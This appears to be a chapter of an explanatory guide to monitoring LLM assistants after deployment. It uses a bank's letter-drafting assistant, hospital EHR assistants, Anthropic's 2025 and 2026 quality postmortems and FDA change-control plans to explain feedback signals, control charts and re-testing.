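Drafts can get worse even when nobody at the bank has changed the software. The provider may update the model or reconfigure its servers. The customers may change, for instance if a large local employer closes and most requests then come from people with no income. Or the bank may tighten its limit from one deferral in twelve months to one in eighteen but leave the old page among the documents that the lookup searches. The assistant's answers would then be wrong even though it works as before.

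### Signals from live use

Organisations can rarely have experts check every answer. At five minutes a draft, checking all 2,000 of the bank's monthly requests would take 167 hours, and hospital systems can handle many more. Staff at Duke University's health system completed 80,465 tasks in 11 months with Scout, a language-model tool that searches and summarises patient records (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*). That is about 7,300 tasks a month, which would take roughly 600 hours to check at the same rate. Staff also wrote 46,485 different prompts, far more than most test sets could cover. The number of people starting to use Scout each day rose 21-fold when Duke opened it to the whole system, so an error rate measured in the quieter months before then may not predict the rate afterwards.

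Most deployers therefore have to combine partial signals. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the easiest to add, but few people press them. Edits and overrides can be collected without extra work, but officers can't correct an error they haven't noticed, and many edits only change the tone.

Complaints come from the people the letters affect, and can describe a failure that nobody had thought to look for. They miss customers who don't know anything went wrong. Someone the bank wrongly refuses in a polite letter that cites the policy has little reason to doubt it. Complaints also arrive late, and the number of complaints means little without the number of letters sent. Pan and colleagues note the same problem with AI incidents generally, which people often report without any record of how much the system was used.

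Random expert review is the only one of these signals that directly estimates the error rate across all drafts, because the sample doesn't depend on who noticed a problem or gave feedback. It is expensive, and a small sample will usually miss rare errors. Reviewers may also become stricter or more lenient over the year. The bank can check for this by including a few old drafts with known grades in each month's sample.

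Automated checks can cover every draft. Code can compare dates and amounts with the account record and track totals such as the share of refusals. It can also track inputs, and a sudden fall in the number of scanned letters the lookup finds would be worth investigating the same day. But code misses errors that nobody has written a rule for. An LLM judge can catch a wider range of errors, though its provider may update it too, and a change in the scores could then come from the judge. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring clinical systems by pairing expert review of an answer's reasoning with automated measures such as LLM judges and benchmarks. It also groups systems by capability, such as extracting facts or simplifying text for patients, so a hospital with several fact-extraction tools could look for the same fault in all of them.

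Some evidence about a decision appears only months later, such as whether a customer resumes payments after a payment break ends. But a customer can fall behind even after a sound decision, and the bank gets no such evidence about customers it refused. A refusal that complaint handlers later overturn is better evidence of an error, but the bank gets this evidence only from customers who complain.

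### What ratings revealed in a hospital

*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes et al., 2026), by a mainly Stanford team, provides the best recent evidence on user ratings. It studies an assistant inside the electronic health records of an academic medical centre. Staff type a question about a patient, and one of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4o mini, answers it. Staff can then click thumbs up or thumbs down and add a comment. The researchers counted a thumbs down as a rejection.

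Between September 2025 and April 2026, the logs recorded 74,729 interactions. Staff rated 1,196 of them, or 1.6 per cent. The researchers kept only the first question in each conversation, which left 985, then removed 96 entries with missing data and 11 from people testing the system's defences. Users had rejected a third of the remaining 878 answers.

The researchers wanted to predict a rejection before the model answered, so that the hospital could add a warning or withhold the answer. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on past ratings. Its possible inputs were the text of the question, the user's job type, the department, the language model that would answer, and the length of the patient's record. They tried all 31 combinations of inputs, chose the one that performed best on four weeks of data, and tested it on the following 19 weeks, retraining the model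 each week.

They judged success by the AUROC, another name for the AUC used for the sepsis models. Here it measures how reliably rejected questions got higher risk scores than accepted ones, and 0.5 is again no better than chance.

| Information used for the prediction | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Question text, job, department and language model | 0.719 |
| Job, department and language model | 0.715 |
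| Department only | 0.661 |
| Question text only | 0.618 |
| LLM judge, better of two versions | 0.530 |

The wording of the question added almost nothing to the prediction once it accounted for who was asking, where they worked and which model would answer. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected nine of ten answers and nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician complained of false information, and another objected that a summary left out the patient's pacemaker, earlier stents and reason for admission. Unell and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may find a high-level summary sufficient. The ratings also don't rule out that the nurse practitioners overlooked similar omissions.

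Rejection rates also differed by language model. Users rejected 47 per cent of GPT-4o mini's answers and 26 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's, though the two models may have received different kinds of question.

The poor result for LLM judges may not apply to judges that read finished answers, because their task is different and probably easier. The judge tested, GPT-4.1, had to predict the user's reaction from the question, with or without details of the user and the model. It never saw the answer and had no past ratings to learn from.

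An AUROC of 0.719 is also less useful in practice than it may sound. The test period contained 427 rated questions and 168 rejections. At a strict setting, the model flagged 25 questions, 22 of them correctly, and missed the other 146 rejections. At the loosest setting, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but flagged 415 of the 427 questions. The paper presents this setting as suitable for triggering extra safeguards. Staff would soon ignore a warning that appeared on 97 per cent of answers, but a hospital could use the setting for an automatic check that staff never see.

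A larger problem is that 98.4 per cent of interactions had no rating. Residents used the assistant often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it more readily. People with strong reactions may also be more likely to rate an answer. Suppose users were dissatisfied with only 10 per cent of answers, but were 4.5 times as likely to rate those answers as the rest. A third of the ratings would then be rejections, as in the study. Nobody knows the true ratio, so the hospital can't calculate the rate of dissatisfaction from its ratings.

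Trends in the ratings have the same weakness. The study's counts imply that rejections rose from about 27 per cent of ratings in the first three months to 39 per cent in the following 19 weeks. The answers may have got worse, or different people may have started rating them.

Even a complete set of ratings would not measure errors. Users may give a thumbs down to a correct answer in the wrong format, or a thumbs up to a fluent summary with the wrong dose because they didn't check it. Ratings are more useful for deciding what experts should review. The bank could have a senior officer read every draft that a colleague rejects, plus a random sample of all drafts, and calculate its error rate only from the random sample.

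### Telling a real change from chance

Suppose the reviewers find eight errors in 100 random drafts this month, when they usually find five. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps them decide whether to investigate. It plots each month's error rate against a limit that chance alone would rarely cross. If the usual error rate is p and the reviewers check n random cases, the conventional upper limit is:

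p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard deviation of the monthly rate, a measure of how much the rate varies by chance. With a usual rate of 5 per cent and 100 cases, the standard deviation is 2.18 percentage points and the limit is about 11.5 per cent. The bank would therefore investigate at 12 errors, but not at eight.

This limit produces only about one false alarm in 20 years, but it is slow to detect a real rise in errors. If the true error rate doubles to 10 per cent, the chance of finding 12 or more errors in a month is only about 30 per cent. On average, the bank would need 3.4 months to notice, and there is a 12 per cent chance that it would have no alarm in the first six months. Meanwhile, the assistant would produce an extra 100 wrong drafts every month.

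Larger samples help a great deal. The table assumes five minutes of expert time per draft.

| Cases reviewed a month | Expert hours | Upper limit | Chance of flagging a doubling in any month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8 | 11.5% | 30% |
| 200 | 17 | 9.6% | 53% |
| 300 | 25 | 8.8% | 75% |
| 500 | 42 | 7.9% | 94% |

The bank can also lower the limit, which requires no extra reviewing. With a limit of two standard deviations instead of three, ten errors in 100 cases would trigger an investigation. The chance of flagging a doubled error rate rises to 55 per cent a month, and false alarms rise to about one every three years. Pan and colleagues advise choosing a monitoring method by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from late detection. For letters to people who have lost their jobs, one needless investigation every three years seems a small burden in return for earlier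 detection.

Targeted samples are even better when the bank knows where errors are likely. Suppose a new scanner format causes the lookup to miss earlier deferrals, and the error rate among the 100 monthly requests from customers with such deferrals jumps from 5 to 40 per cent. The overall rate rises only from 5 to 6.75 per cent, so a random sample of 100 has about a 4 per cent chance of exceeding the three-deviation limit in a given month. If the reviewers instead sample 50 requests from this group and compare the error rate with a limit set for the group, they are almost certain to detect the fault in the first month.

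If the total stays at 100, targeting leaves only 50 random cases, and the chance of flagging a general doubling falls from 30 to 12 per cent. The targeted sample also covers only groups that somebody thought to watch.

It is safer to keep the usual error rate set at the original sign-off and change it only after a deliberate decision. If the bank recalculates the rate each quarter from the most recent months, a slow rise in errors will also raise the chart's limit, and the chart may never trigger an alarm.

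### The faults that degraded Claude in 2025

A deployer that buys access to a model also depends on the provider's monitoring. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes how three faults in its infrastructure degraded the answers of its Claude models for several weeks. The models are now old, but few providers have explained such an episode in this much detail.

| Fault | Effect | Timing |
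| --- | --- | --- |
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | Began 5 August; main fix 4 September |
| A wrong setting on some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| New code exposed a compiler bug | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Began in late August; rolled back on 4 and 12 September |

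The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much worse, and it peaked two days later at 16 per cent of requests. About 30 per cent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

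Users started reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company still did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic already ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one bad step may not lower the score for the whole task. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, in which a modest decline is hard to tell from chance. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also overlapped and caused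 different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

The compiler bug was particularly hard to find because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behavior could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

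A bank could not have expected to detect the routing fault in its early weeks. At 0.8 per cent, the fault would have affected about 16 of 2,000 requests, and a monthly review of 100 drafts would have included about one affected draft. The stray characters would have been easy to catch, since a few lines of code can flag a letter that contains an unexpected alphabet. Anthropic has added a test of this kind to its release process. It also promised to build more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its live systems.

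The effects depended on where a customer bought the model. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the routing fault peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 per cent. Two banks using the same model could therefore have been affected to very different degrees. News that a model has degraded is a good reason to run tests, but it does not show that a particular bank's drafts have suffered.

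### What should trigger a re-test

Monitoring detects a change after it has reached customers. If the bank knows about a change in advance, it can test first, and the tests it needs depend on what is changing.

| Change | What to test before release |
| --- | --- |
| New model version | The whole test set, with repeated runs; experts also grade a fresh sample to recalibrate the LLM judge |
| New wording in the prompt | The whole test set, since one instruction can affect unrelated answers |
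| New documents or search settings | Whether the lookup still finds the right passages, then the cases that rely on them |
| New policy or law | The affected cases, after experts have corrected the reference answers |
| New group of users | New cases from that group, and a session with some of its members |

Re-testing after a policy change is easy to mishandle. If the bank moves from one deferral in twelve months to one in eighteen and reruns the old test set, an assistant that still applies the twelve-month limit will pass, and one that follows the new rule may fail.

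A fixed test set lets teams compare versions. According to an Anthropic article on testing AI agents, teams without one wait for complaints, reproduce each fault by hand and hope that the fix has broken nothing else. They also can't tell a real decline from noise.

A small change to a prompt can do more damage than expected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a second series of problems, in spring 2026, including one caused by an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no decline. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. They withdrew the instruction four days after its release. Similarly, if a bank tells its assistant to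 write shorter letters, the assistant could leave out the sentence about interest.

Another fault in the same series made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version. A bank should likewise test with its live settings, because a test environment with a slightly different prompt or search index may not show faults that occur in live use.

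### Comparing the old version with the new

Both versions should answer the same cases. Suppose the old assistant fails 15 of 300 cases and the new one fails 12, having fixed eight of the old failures and introduced five new ones. Only these 13 cases help to show which version is better. If the two were equally good, the new one would still do better on at least eight of the 13 about 29 per cent of the time, so the bank has little evidence of an improvement. It should still read the five new failures, because wrongly refusing one customer in difficulty could do more harm than correcting eight greetings does good.

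Testing both versions on the same cases also reduces the number of cases needed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95 to 92 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level, the bank would need about 1,060 cases for each version if it drew separate samples. With shared cases, it would need about 430, assuming that the new version gets 4 per cent of them wrong that the old version got right, and 1 per cent right that the old version got wrong. Many test sets are smaller than this, so a result of "no decline" often means only that the test set was too small to detect a slight decline.

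After passing the fixed set, the new version can run silently beside the old one on live requests and then take over in stages, as the original did. If it exceeds a limit, the bank rolls back to the previous version. This is possible only if the bank has kept the old prompt, search settings and documents, and the provider still offers the old model. The test system that Khatchadourian and Franco built for financial tasks records the version of the document collection and the source of each retrieved passage, so an auditor can replay a decision after the documents have changed.

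Rolling back one part can create a combination that nobody has tested, such as last month's prompt with this month's model. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the bank has to use its fallback, with officers writing the letters themselves, until it has a working version.

When a wrong letter reaches a customer, the bank should first search its logs for other customers with the same problem and put things right for them. Then a tester makes a permanent test case from the saved inputs, as after a user session, and runs it on the faulty version first. If the test never fails there in several runs, it does not reproduce the fault, so a pass after the repair would not show that the repair worked. Reliability engineers call this cycle a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Pan and colleagues recommend comparing failures before and after each repair, relative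 to how much people used the system. For example, five failures after a repair may be an improvement on four before it if requests have tripled.

### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, medical device manufacturers must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works better for devices that change every few years than for software that manufacturers want to improve every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for specified future changes in its first application, or in a new application for an existing device.

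According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. For example, a company whose software finds fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from more types of scanner. The company would state where the new images will come from, how accurate the retrained software must be for each group of patients, and how hospitals will be told about the change. It would also assess the risks, such as the software improving on new scanners but getting worse on old ones. If the new version meets the plan's criteria, the company can release it without another application.

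The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance explains what happens when a company departs from its plan, for instance by releasing retrained software that missed the performance criteria. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application, and the FDA can take legal action over a device that does not follow its plan. The guidance is not binding, but companies must still follow the law on such devices.

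The same edition recommends that the labelling state that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. It also suggests telling users what has changed, for example through a version history. A hospital can then rerun its own tests, since FDA approval of a plan does not show that the new version works with that hospital's scanners and patients.

Other countries may adopt similar schemes. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

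A bank or hospital can use the same method for its own sign-offs. The business owner might agree in advance that developers may correct a broken link or add a policy page once the automated tests pass. A new model version might need a full comparison that shows no new failures among customers in difficulty, and any use on a new type of loan might need a fresh sign-off. Setting these rules beforehand makes it harder to relax a criterion when a popular new model narrowly misses it.

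Language models don't fit the FDA's scheme well, because the device manufacturer often doesn't control the model. A plan covers changes that the manufacturer intends to make, but the supplier of a general-purpose model may change it on its own schedule. The FDA raised this problem in August 2026 in a discussion paper, which is neither draft nor final guidance (FDA, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The paper contains 26 questions by one count (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*), and the comment period closed on 19 October.

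The law firm Covington (2026) reports that one question is how manufacturers can detect and respond to updates to a model that another company supplies. Under another proposal, a model's developer could file information about the model with the FDA. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device's maker would still have to show that the finished product is safe and effective.

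Covington also reports that the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for robust monitoring afterwards. There is a reasonable case for this, since no pre-release tests can cover everything that doctors and patients will type. According to RAPS, the FDA's outside advisers have suggested some of the necessary tools, including periodic review of chat transcripts, error reports to manufacturers and a central database of errors. But patients are exposed to any fault until monitoring finds it, and as the control chart example shows, even a doubled error rate can go unnoticed for months. Before accepting monitoring in place of earlier tests, a regulator could ask how large a decline would have to be for the manufacturer's plan to detect it, and how many patients would use the device before then.
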